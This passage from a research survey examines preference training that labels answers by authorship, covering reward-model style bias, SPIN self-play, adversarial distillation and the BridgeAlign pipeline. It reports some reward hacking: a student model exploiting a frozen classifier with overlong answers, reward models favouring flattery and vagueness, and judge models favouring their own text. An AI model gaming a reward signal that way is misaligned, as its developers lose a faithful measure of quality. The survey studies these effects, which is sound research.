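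For trained reward models, the evidence is less direct. *ReMoDetect* (2024) reported that a reward model scored text from preference-trained models above human text, but the model answers may have been better. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing different reward models' scores for the same answers, which held answer quality constant. Each group of reward models slightly favoured answers from the language model it was built on. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on data made for the Tülu models scored Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on another collection did.

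*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models scored answers higher or lower depending on how closely their style resembled that of particular language models. The researchers reduced a length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation. The same fix did not work for style, probably because style is represented together with other things the reward model measures.

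So reward models respond to whose style an answer has, but it is still uncertain whether they favour model text over equally good human text. If they do, their bias is opposite to that of the labels in a dataset like the Gutenberg pairs, where the human answer is always the chosen one. A developer who used a reward model's scores instead of those labels might then replace a bias toward human text with a bias toward model text.

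### A cue planted on purpose

Researchers can test whether training uses a cue by adding one themselves. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with strict constraints, such as a maximum sentence length.

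In each dataset, the chosen answers were correct and shared an irrelevant feature. For example, the chosen answers about a document might all contain a date, while the rejected ones didn't. The researchers put this pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested the models on ordinary questions. The table gives average accuracy for the three models, with the 10% condition first.

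| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: solution contains "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: result is always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Document: answer contains a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Document: answer contains a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
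| Document: answer lies late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Document: chosen answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: answer uses only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In two further instruction tasks, SFT and KTO scored below 1% and DPO between 4% and 13%, too low for a useful comparison.

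DPO's accuracy fell by at most three points, and the planted words and dates changed it by less than one point. But accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned such a cue, because a model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer correctly. Shuieh and colleagues didn't report how often the trained models produced the planted features.

The "no answer" condition is more informative because a model that follows the pattern gets the question wrong. SFT lost 36 points, which is not surprising because it had trained mostly on examples in which "no answer" was the text to reproduce. KTO lost 11 points and DPO only 2.5. Preference training can evidently pick up a planted pattern, although DPO was much less affected than SFT or KTO.

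DPO may simply have changed the models less. SFT made three passes over the data and DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was almost seven times as high. The DPO models' accuracy on document questions stayed between 28% and 31%, regardless of the pattern or how common it was. The results don't include a score for the models before training, so it's unclear how much they learned from DPO.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more susceptible than SFT to surface cues in document questions, where SFT usually scored higher. Their figures give this little support, because the gap already existed when only 10% of the data had the pattern, and SFT had the two large drops when the share rose to 90%.

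The experiment also differs greatly from the authorship confound. It tested one planted pattern at a time, and the chosen answers were right while the rejected ones were wrong, so the labels also strongly signalled quality. In a dataset labelled by source, source cues can be the stronger signal. A developer therefore can't use DPO's good result in arithmetic to predict how it will behave with novels.

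### Cues that nobody planted

Ordinary preference data contains accidental cues, and reward models seem to use them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train several leading reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

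The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The mismatch was mild for lists, because people liked them too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

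A correlation like this can't prove that the training pairs were responsible. Bharadwaj and colleagues got closer to a causal test by further training reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always the rejected one. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, so the labels affect how much weight a reward model puts on style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training a language model against a reward model can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a much larger one.

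Language models can absorb an author's habits from training text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. However, they used SFT, which teaches every quirk in the text, whereas DPO doesn't reinforce quirks that the chosen and rejected answers share.

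DPO may not amplify every cue in its training data, and the phrase "rather than" is a possible example. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that human raters favoured answers containing the phrase in two preference datasets, even allowing for length. Four reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length. In the data used to train Tülu 3, the odds of being chosen were about 9% higher for answers with the phrase. But when the researchers had Tülu 3 8B write papers before and after its DPO stage, use of the phrase did not rise consistently. It went from 0.04 to 0.09 uses per 1,000 words for papers based on 2019 abstracts, and from 0.44 to 0.22 for those based on 2026 abstracts. Both comparisons rest on a handful of uses, and a 9% difference in odds is a far weaker cue than the ones that separate human from model prose.

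Researchers trained models to prefer human over machine news text, using authorship as the label. Detectors then did worse on the models' output, but the overall gap in measured linguistic features between that output and human text barely changed.

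## SPIN: preferring reference answers to the model's own

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is the strongest evidence that training on authorship labels can improve a model as well as change how it writes. Chen and colleagues used it, with no judge to rate the pairs, to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average above what the same model reached through DPO on pairs that GPT-4 had rated.

### The loop

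SPIN starts where SFT stops. A further pass over answers that a model has already learned to reproduce gains little, yet the model's own answers still differ visibly from the dataset's. SPIN turns that difference into preference pairs:

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in the SFT dataset.
2. A copy of the model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. The dataset's answer is chosen, the model's own is rejected, and the current model serves as the reference model.
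3. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the loop starts again.

Chen and colleagues derive this from a game between a detector and a writer. The detector scores each answer by how strongly it seems to come from the dataset. The writer is then updated to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from its previous version. Such games usually need two networks, but here training the detector also produces the next writer. This works because the writer's problem has the same closed-form solution as in the DPO derivation, with the score in place of the reward. If the score is defined as the new model's implicit reward, that solution is the new model itself.

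SPIN is expected to improve on SFT because its rejected answers are samples of the model's own mistakes, which SFT never shows the model. These answers should also become harder to distinguish from the dataset's as the model improves, much as a chess program faces a stronger opponent when it plays its latest version.

In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. After SFT, the model gave precise percentages, such as 55% by car, which Chen and colleagues suspect it made up. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about lacking current data and said that buses had historically been the most popular option. After one round of SPIN, the model also said it had no current data, and it gave no percentages.

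The model did less well on a similar question about the economy of the town of Horsham. In the first round, it learned to open with the dataset's disclaimer about lacking current data. By the third round, it still gave the disclaimer but followed it with growth forecasts of 2.3% a year for the town and 2.8% for the region, which it attributed to a 2019 report by PwC. The model improved in substance on a reading question about whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place, which it answered wrongly before SPIN and after the first round, but correctly after the second and third.

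### Where the loop should stop

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper establishes that once a model matches the dataset, leaving it unchanged is optimal for every λ, so training can stop there. If the model still differs from the dataset, there is some λ for which leaving it unchanged is not optimal.

The proof of the second half compares the current model with one that matches the dataset. At λ = 0 both have a loss of log 2, because every margin is zero. As λ rises from zero, the loss of the matching model changes at a rate of

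−½ × [KL(data, model) + KL(model, data)]

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The rate is negative unless the two distributions are the same, so for a small enough λ the matching model has the lower loss.

The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the dataset's distribution. It identifies the point at which the training loop stops changing the model, but doesn't guarantee that the loop reaches it. Chen and colleagues also accept that a fixed dataset limits how well the model can perform.

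SPIN's settings would not have made the model match the data if each round had reached its exact optimum. Most of training used λ = 0.1, where an exact update would reverse the gap between model and data and make it nine times as large. The fourth and last round raised λ to 5.0, where an exact update would shrink the gap by a fifth. Training probably stopped well short of the exact optimum, since scores rose in every round and each round made only two passes over the data at a very low learning rate.

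### Results on Zephyr-7B

Chen and colleagues started with a version of Zephyr-7B, built on Mistral-7B and trained with SFT on the UltraChat200k dataset. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and had the model answer each one. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, so each of those rounds used 100,000. Four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The SPIN paper reports an average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The table includes three of those tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) and MMLU (knowledge of many subjects). It also includes MT-Bench, a separate test in which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of ten.

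| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 rated pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
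| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | – |

One more pass of SFT made the model slightly worse, so the model learned more from the dataset's answers when they were paired with its own answers than when they were presented alone. In its second round, SPIN also outperformed DPO without using any ratings. The DPO pairs had different prompts and answers, though, so the type of label wasn't the only difference.

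GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of SPIN's gain on the leaderboard. Both have fixed correct answers, so a model can't raise its score by imitating the dataset's style alone, as it might on MT-Bench. Style may still have helped a little, because a model that writes out its working does better at mathematics and a cautious one may do better on TruthfulQA. The MMLU score fell by about a point, which suggests that SPIN changed how the model used its knowledge but added little new knowledge.

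When training continued for longer within the first round, the score soon levelled off and never reached the second round's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repeated rounds are necessary. But the experiment doesn't separate two effects of starting a new round. The new round supplies fresh rejected answers, and it also replaces the reference model, which resets every margin to zero and gives every pair its full weight in training again.

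The SPIN paper describes its method as learning to tell a model's responses from human ones, but it also states that UltraChat's 1.4 million dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. OpenAI's models, rather than people, therefore wrote the chosen answers, and a much smaller model wrote the rejected ones, so it was usually safe to assume the chosen answer was better. The small model had also just been trained to imitate UltraChat, which should have removed some of the difference in style before SPIN began. A chat model gets no such preparation if its preference pairs are its first training on old novels. SPIN's results are good evidence for learning from a stronger model's answers in this way, but much weaker evidence for learning from human ones.

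### Scores that fall after a peak

Two later papers, by overlapping groups of researchers, found that SPIN's gains did not last. Wang and colleagues proposed replacing it with SPACE, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed T-SPIN in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. Both groups trained on 50,000 UltraChat prompts for five rounds, but they averaged scores over different sets of ten benchmarks, so scores in the table are comparable only within an experiment.

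| Experiment and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Zephyr-7B: SPIN | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| SPACE paper, Mistral-7B: SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE paper, Mistral-7B: SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| T-SPIN paper, Zephyr-7B: SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
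| T-SPIN paper, Zephyr-7B: T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

In both reruns, SPIN peaked in the third round and then lost between half a point and a point. The original run kept improving through its fourth and last round, but it mixed each round's pairs with the previous round's, whereas the T-SPIN paper's rerun used only new pairs. The SPACE comparison also differed from the original run in using a base Mistral-7B, although SPIN is meant to follow SFT.

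Both reruns also dipped in the second round and recovered in the third. On GSM8K, the Mistral model's scores went from 38.3 to 32.9, then to 40.3, then to 34.9. Overshooting could produce this alternation, because each round would reverse part of the one before. But random variation could too, and the Zephyr rerun's GSM8K scores rose in the second round.

### Does the objective become constant?

Both papers attribute the decline to the loss itself. They argue that the loss becomes constant as the model's answers approach the dataset's, so it no longer constrains the model.

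This holds only if the two answers in each pair are identical. A model can match the dataset's distribution without ever repeating its answers, just as two equally good writers given the same prompt will write different stories. SPIN samples the model's answer independently of the dataset's, so for open-ended prompts the two will almost never be identical.

Suppose the model matches the data, and take two different answers, a and b. When they appear as a pair, each is the chosen answer half the time. If a new model favors a over b by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 when a is chosen and 2.13 when b is. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a margin of zero. A margin of 1 in either direction gives an average of 0.81. The loss is therefore lowest when the model doesn't change, and a small margin m raises it by about m²/8. Chen and colleagues prove the general case in their appendix, using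 the convexity of the loss.

The SPACE paper's proof that its own method is stable makes the same unjustified inference from equal distributions to equal answers. SPIN's objective is the loss of a difference, but the paper writes it as a difference between two losses, which would average out to a constant once the distributions matched. The curvature of SPIN's actual loss penalizes both directions. The criticism would hold for a linear loss, which Chen and colleagues considered but rejected for a different reason, that it can fall without limit.

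A weaker form of the criticism is more plausible. Near the optimum, the consistent differences between the dataset's answers and the model's have almost disappeared, yet each pair still has a weight of about one half. Each prompt has only one dataset answer and one or two from the model, so the accidental differences between them don't cancel out. Repeated passes could train the model on those accidental differences, and its scores would drift. This requires SPIN's answers to have become close to the dataset's by the third round, which researchers could check by training a classifier to tell them apart.

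T-SPIN's ablation also counts against the original explanation. One version compared only the dataset's answer with the latest model's, which is the kind of objective that is supposed to become constant. Its average dipped in the second round, then levelled off without declining, at 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79 in the next three.

### Two repairs

SPACE replaces the comparison within a pair by a yes-or-no classification of each answer, in which the model learns whether the answer came from the dataset. With equal numbers of each kind, the loss is

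loss = −log σ(reward of dataset answer) − log σ(−reward of model answer)

In first-round measurements, SPIN widened the gap between the dataset's answers and the model's own but made the dataset's answers less probable, while SPACE made them more probable. SPACE improved in all five rounds, raising scores on GSM8K from 37.7 to 46.0 and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 23.6 to 35.9.

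Two things besides the new loss could also explain the result. SPACE's reward is the log-ratio with no multiplier, which corresponds to λ = 1. The exact optimum at that value is the dataset's distribution, whereas the optimum at SPIN's published setting of 0.1 lies far beyond it. Mistral-7B also had not been through SFT, so it stood to gain from any method that directly raised the probability of good answers.

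Like SPIN, SPACE gained more from a new round than from extra passes over the first round's answers. Sampling three answers per prompt instead of one raised the first round's average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions averaged 51.83. The extra answers nearly tripled the time per round, from about 4 hours to over 11.

T-SPIN adds a third answer to every pair, written by the model before any self-play. It trains the model to rank the dataset's answer above the latest model's, and the latest model's above the original model's. The second comparison has a weight of 0.1 and is meant to keep providing a training signal after the signal from the first has faded. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so an answer's reward is its log-probability. It does this because in nearly half of SPIN's examples, the answer with the higher reward had the lower log-probability, as with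 the novelist's passage in the harbour example.

T-SPIN's final score was 43.47, compared with 40.62 for SPIN and 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat examples. Almost nine tenths of its total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. Without the third answer, its final score was 41.79, about 1.7 points lower. A version that kept the third answer but restored the reference model also did worse than full T-SPIN in every round.

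In theory, dropping the reference model creates a problem because it removes SPIN's stopping point. A zero margin in SPIN means that the model hasn't changed from the reference model, whereas in T-SPIN's main comparison it means that both answers are equally probable. If a model matched the dataset, and both used a stylistic habit in 90% of answers, T-SPIN's main comparison would push the habit towards 50%. The third answer doesn't generally correct this. Scores were still rising after five rounds, so the problem did no visible harm in that time.

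### Retraining the classifier as the model improves

SPIN uses one model both to write answers and to classify who wrote them. Other researchers have trained a separate classifier and used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, usually for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), for teachers whose text is available but whose probabilities are not.

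The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The students were five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each student and its classifier, which started as a copy of the student, first trained on the teacher's answers for one pass. Then the student wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned to favour those the classifier scored highest, while the classifier kept training to score the teacher's answers above the student's latest ones.

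To test whether updating the classifier mattered, Chi and colleagues trained one on the output of a student after SFT, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's, which averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the classifier was updated instead, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

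This is probably because a frozen classifier has learned only what separates the teacher from one version of the student. If the teacher's answers tend to be more detailed, the classifier rewards extra detail, and no example in its training data shows that 1,300 tokens is too many. When the classifier keeps training, those overlong answers enter its data as student answers, and it stops rewarding them. A source cue is therefore less dangerous if the classifier can change after the student overuses that cue.

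Updating didn't entirely stop answers from getting longer. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers averaged 345 tokens before training, 320 after SFT and 414 after GAD. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

GPT-4o compared each student's answers with its own, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The same Qwen student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% in almost every comparison with the original model or with SFT. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, so the judges were not rewarding students for copying the teacher's phrasing.

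Replacing the 3-billion-parameter student's classifier with a better one of 7 billion parameters lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Skipping the student's initial SFT also hurt, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the two authors' answers being too easy to tell apart at the start. Scoring each answer separately, as SPACE does, gave 47.9, compared with 48.9 for the pairwise loss. This is further evidence that a loss based on gaps isn't inherently unstable.

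### How fresh the rejected answers should be

Constant updating can make the reward erratic. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best classifier score is the log-ratio of teacher to student probabilities, the same density ratio as in the DPO case. Each change in the student therefore changes the score the classifier should learn. In their example, the teacher gives one of two kinds of answer 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, so the ideal reward gap between the two kinds is 2.77. If half the student answers come from slightly earlier versions that gave it 50% of the time, the gap falls to 2.01.

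In practice, they took half of each classifier batch from a pool covering roughly the last 16 training steps, while the student still learned only from its own new answers. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD across two students and three model judges. In one monitored run, the updated classifier in standard GAD scored the student's answers above the teacher's more than half the time at six checks, compared with one check when the pool was used. Such dips in classifier accuracy would be expected if the student had overshot the teacher on some cue before the classifier was updated to correct for it. The original SPIN experiment also mixed newer and older rejected answers.

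The rejected answers don't always need to be updated as the model trains. In *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each student model wrote one set of answers before any training, and these were used as the rejected answers throughout. After a short SFT stage, the student trained with ordinary DPO to prefer GPT-5-Chat's answers to its own. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 hours instead of 40.

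The rejected answers worked best when they came from the student itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.2 with its own answers as the rejected ones, 48.0 with a Llama model's, and 47.7 with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the original answers with new ones during training lowered the score to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when the switch happened. SODA attributes this to the improved student's answers no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's. SPIN and SPACE instead found that a new round of answers helped.

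Another explanation is that the model overshoots, because rejected answers from the untrained student keep pushing it away from its original behavior even after it matches the teacher. SODA's 8-billion-parameter Llama did score above the teacher on all four test sets, but the scores GPT-4o gave barely distinguish these models. On one set, an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 50.0 and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9.

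SODA's fixed answers also didn't cause the problems that GAD's frozen classifier did, and the difference may be due to the training methods. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new text and rewards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. DPO trains only on the pairs it has, and each pair's influence shrinks as its margin grows.

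## BridgeAlign: human documents against model documents

In the self-play experiments, the chosen answers came from stronger models. BridgeAlign, a 2026 pipeline for training models on the humanities and social sciences, used web documents instead, which is closer to comparing human text with model text. BridgeAlign trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of documents under several labelling rules. When the human document was always labelled as the better one, the model performed slightly worse than before training. The paper suggests that the model may have learned superficial cues about a document's source, but also notes that many of the labels may have been wrong. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the wrong labels contributed more to the decline.

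### From a web page to a preference pair

A web page rarely comes with the question it answers, so BridgeAlign works backwards from the document:

1. A language model scores web documents on twelve criteria of quality, and the pipeline keeps those with at least 45 points out of 60. About 9% of 15 million documents reached that score.
2. A model removes menus, advertisements and other debris from the page. Its prompt forbids paraphrase and asks it to preserve the author's tone.
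3. A model writes an instruction to which the document could be the answer. The instruction gives the genre, main points, structure and length, and describes a persona for the writer to adopt.
4. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, writes a new document from the instruction. The pipeline drops the pair if the new document doesn't match the core content of the original.

The result was 210,000 instructions, each with a web document and a model document on the same subject. Qwen3-8B had written neither document, so all the text was off-policy. A model had also processed the "human" documents in the second step, and it may have left traces in them even though it was not allowed to paraphrase.

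Matching the subject of the two documents removes some cues to their source but leaves many others. In one example, the web document is a review of a recital by the pianist Nicolas Hodges. The critic admires the Schumann, complains of too much pedal and ends with "A fine recital." The reconstructed instruction is to write an essay of about 424 tokens, the length of the original, on the thesis that a performer's mastery lies in balancing repetition with nuance. Qwen's essay is 593 tokens long and concludes that technical precision and emotional authenticity are "not adversaries but collaborators".

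Length and phrasing would both help identify the author here. The critic also never set out to argue the thesis in the instruction, so the review is arguably the weaker answer to that instruction. Training a model to prefer the review could teach the model to ignore part of what the user asked for.

### Three labelling rules

The researchers compared three main ways of turning these documents into pairs:

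- H-MPO always marks the human document as chosen and Qwen's document as rejected.
- RubricPO scores both documents on the twelve criteria and marks the one with the higher score as chosen.
- BridgePO also takes the higher-scoring document as chosen, but the rejected answer is a deliberately weakened version of that same document.

BridgeAlign trained Qwen3-8B with DPO for one pass over the data, with β at 0.1, and tested it on 17 benchmarks that yield 20 results. The table also includes SFT on instructions and documents from the pipeline, and two variants of BridgePO that ignore the scores, one that always weakens Qwen's document and one that always weakens the human document.

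| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Emotion | Writing | Social interaction | Average of 20 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.20 | 64.52 | 66.63 | 60.70 |
| SFT | – | – | – | – | – | 60.02 |
| H-MPO | Human | Qwen | 44.56 | 62.04 | 69.94 | 60.40 |
| RubricPO | Higher score | Lower score | 49.93 | 65.81 | 68.84 | 61.93 |
| BridgePO | Higher score | Weakened copy | 51.45 | 66.90 | 70.06 | 63.05 |
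| BridgePO v1 | Qwen | Weakened copy | 50.25 | 65.16 | 67.10 | 61.67 |
| BridgePO v2 | Human | Weakened copy | 49.64 | 65.13 | 64.84 | 61.30 |

H-MPO's average was only 0.3 points below the untrained model's, but it scored 4.6 points lower on emotion, 2.5 lower on writing and 1.7 lower on role-playing. Most of the drop on emotion came from EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, where its score fell from 64.1 to 56.5.

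The gain in social interaction is less reliable than it looks. It comes entirely from one of two tests, IQuiz-EQ, where H-MPO's score rose from 57.8 to 65.0. Its score fell slightly on the other test, Social IQa, which contributes more to most models' scores. Nearly all reported IQuiz-EQ scores are multiples of 1.25, which is consistent with a test of 80 questions, so that gain may amount to about six answers.

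H-MPO also gained 7.5 points on CoQA, which tests answering conversational questions about a passage. Every other preference-trained model in the study gained within about a point of that, regardless of its data or labels. Without CoQA and IQuiz-EQ, the untrained model averages 60.1 and H-MPO 59.0, so H-MPO's loss grows to 1.1 points. On the remaining tests, RubricPO still gains 0.7 points and BridgePO gains 1.8.

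H-MPO beat SFT overall, 60.40 to 60.02, but only because it did better on the tests of knowledge, reading and instruction-following, averaging 60.3 to SFT's 58.7. SFT did better, 61.7 to 60.5, on the tests of emotion, role-playing, writing and social interaction, which are closer to what the pairs were supposed to teach.

### Source cues or wrong labels

The researchers' evidence for source cues is that H-MPO's training loss converged faster than RubricPO's. As with the Gutenberg pairs, fast convergence doesn't show which differences between human and model text the model learned, and here the labels alone could explain the faster convergence.

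The scoring model rated Qwen's document higher in 77.6% of pairs and the human document higher in 15.7%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, Qwen's document scored higher in 83% of pairs, so a model that used only authorship could predict that share of RubricPO's labels. Its best margin would be log(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6, and its average loss could not fall below 0.45. Under H-MPO, authorship predicts every label, so the same model could reach a loss close to zero.

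The scores also suggest a simpler explanation for the harm. If they are accurate, H-MPO trained the model to prefer the worse document in more than three quarters of pairs. This would have made the model's writing worse even if it had learned only from differences in quality and not from stock phrases.

BridgePO v2 helps separate these explanations. The chosen document is always human and the rejected one is always a model's rewrite, so authorship again predicts every label. The HLPD detector learned human style from pairs built in much the same way. But in v2 the label should usually be right, because the rewrite is meant to be worse. The model trained on these pairs averaged 61.30, above the untrained model, and had none of H-MPO's losses on emotion or writing.

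Always pairing a human-written chosen text with a model-written rejected one was therefore not enough to make the model worse. The result is also evidence against the idea that H-MPO failed merely because its chosen text was improbable, since v2 used human text too. Training the same model on preference data built from human answers to WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, raised its score to 61.67.

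A weakness of the comparison is that the v2 pairs may have contained fewer source cues than the H-MPO pairs, even though those cues predicted the label just as well. A rewrite shares much of its content and wording with the original, and what two answers share has little effect on the margin.

A more direct test would be to apply H-MPO only to the roughly 33,000 BridgeAlign pairs in which the scoring model gave the human document the higher score. This would keep the confound and remove most of the disputed labels. That should be enough data, because BridgePO made most of its progress in the first 38,000 pairs.

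A third possibility is that the benchmarks' judges are biased against human style. Versions of Claude and Llama graded the open-ended answers on six of the tests of emotion, role-playing and writing, and H-MPO's scores fell on all six, by 1.7 to 7.6 points. If those judges score model prose higher, a model trained away from it would lose points even if readers liked its answers just as well. This can't be the whole explanation, because H-MPO also lost 1.9 points on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing.

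### Whether to believe the scores

The wrong-label explanation depends on the scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also wrote one of the two documents in every pair. Language models often favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on programming problems, but Qwen3-30B had ratios of only 1.05, 1.08 and 1.06 on three benchmarks.

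A bias of that size could not produce a 77.6% to 15.7% split. But Pombal and colleagues compared models with other models, and a judge may treat human text differently. On medical conversations, they also found that judges favoured their own outputs more when scoring communication than when scoring accuracy. BridgeAlign's rubric gives half of its 60 points to "human touch", which covers literary variety, emotional expression, depth of theme and creativity.

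*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the judges seem to favour text like their own even when it is unlabelled.

The blind test of stories by Tutone and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Their model judge, which favoured the AI stories, tended to give lower scores on all eleven qualities, including originality and surprise, to stories that were less predictable to it. Qwen's own documents would presumably be more predictable to Qwen than a stranger's web page. Among the human stories alone, the judge's scores for surprise had almost no correlation with readers' scores (0.01).

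BridgeAlign's own figures are another reason for caution. A model judge used the rubric to grade Qwen3-8B's answers, before BridgeAlign training, to 10,000 questions outside the humanities, and they averaged 56.2 out of 60. Nearly four fifths of the web documents that met the 45-point threshold scored 54 or less. The texts and subjects differ, but an ordinary chat model already seems to score close to the maximum. Either its prose is better than most of the selected web writing, or the rubric rewards things that chat models do anyway.

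Accuracy counts for at most 2.5 of the 60 points, while emotional expression alone counts for 7.5. In the recital review, the critic mentions the "sustained use of different keys", probably meaning keys the pianist held down. Qwen's essay turns this into an oscillation between major and minor keys. A rubric weighted towards literary qualities could easily give the more elaborate version a higher score, even though only the critic had heard the concert.

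The rubric seems to measure something beyond authorship. When the researchers replaced their humanities documents and criteria with generic ones, RubricPO's average on the tests of emotion, role-playing, writing and social interaction dropped from 63.5 to 61.6. But they changed both at once, so the criteria may not account for the whole drop.

RubricPO's improvement over H-MPO is therefore hard to interpret. It may come from better labels, but RubricPO also reversed the confound. Most of its chosen documents came from Qwen3-30B-A3B and most of its rejected ones from people, so a model could reduce the loss by sounding more like Qwen. Even before training, Qwen3-8B was probably also more likely to write the chosen documents than the rejected ones. If the benchmarks' judges favour model prose, sounding more like Qwen would also raise RubricPO's scores.

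### When human text loses

Human readers might have disagreed with the scoring model, but the direction of the disagreement would depend on the readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons when the models were only prompted. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the models' passages 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred the models' passages in both conditions.

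Lay readers also often disagree with each other about which prose is better. In the related experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, college-educated general readers had a kappa of 0.08, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Trained writers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.41. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split across earlier studies between lay readers, who often prefer AI texts, and literary experts, who favour professional writers.

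None of these experiments matches BridgeAlign closely. Its model documents came from a prompt alone, as in the condition where experts strongly preferred the human passages. But its human documents came from the web rather than from expert writers asked to write for a competition.

Translation offers firmer evidence, because annotators can check each answer against the source text. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined records from the annual WMT evaluations, where annotators mark errors in both human reference translations and machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, its rank ranged from second to ninth across three pairs. Depending on the campaign, annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments.

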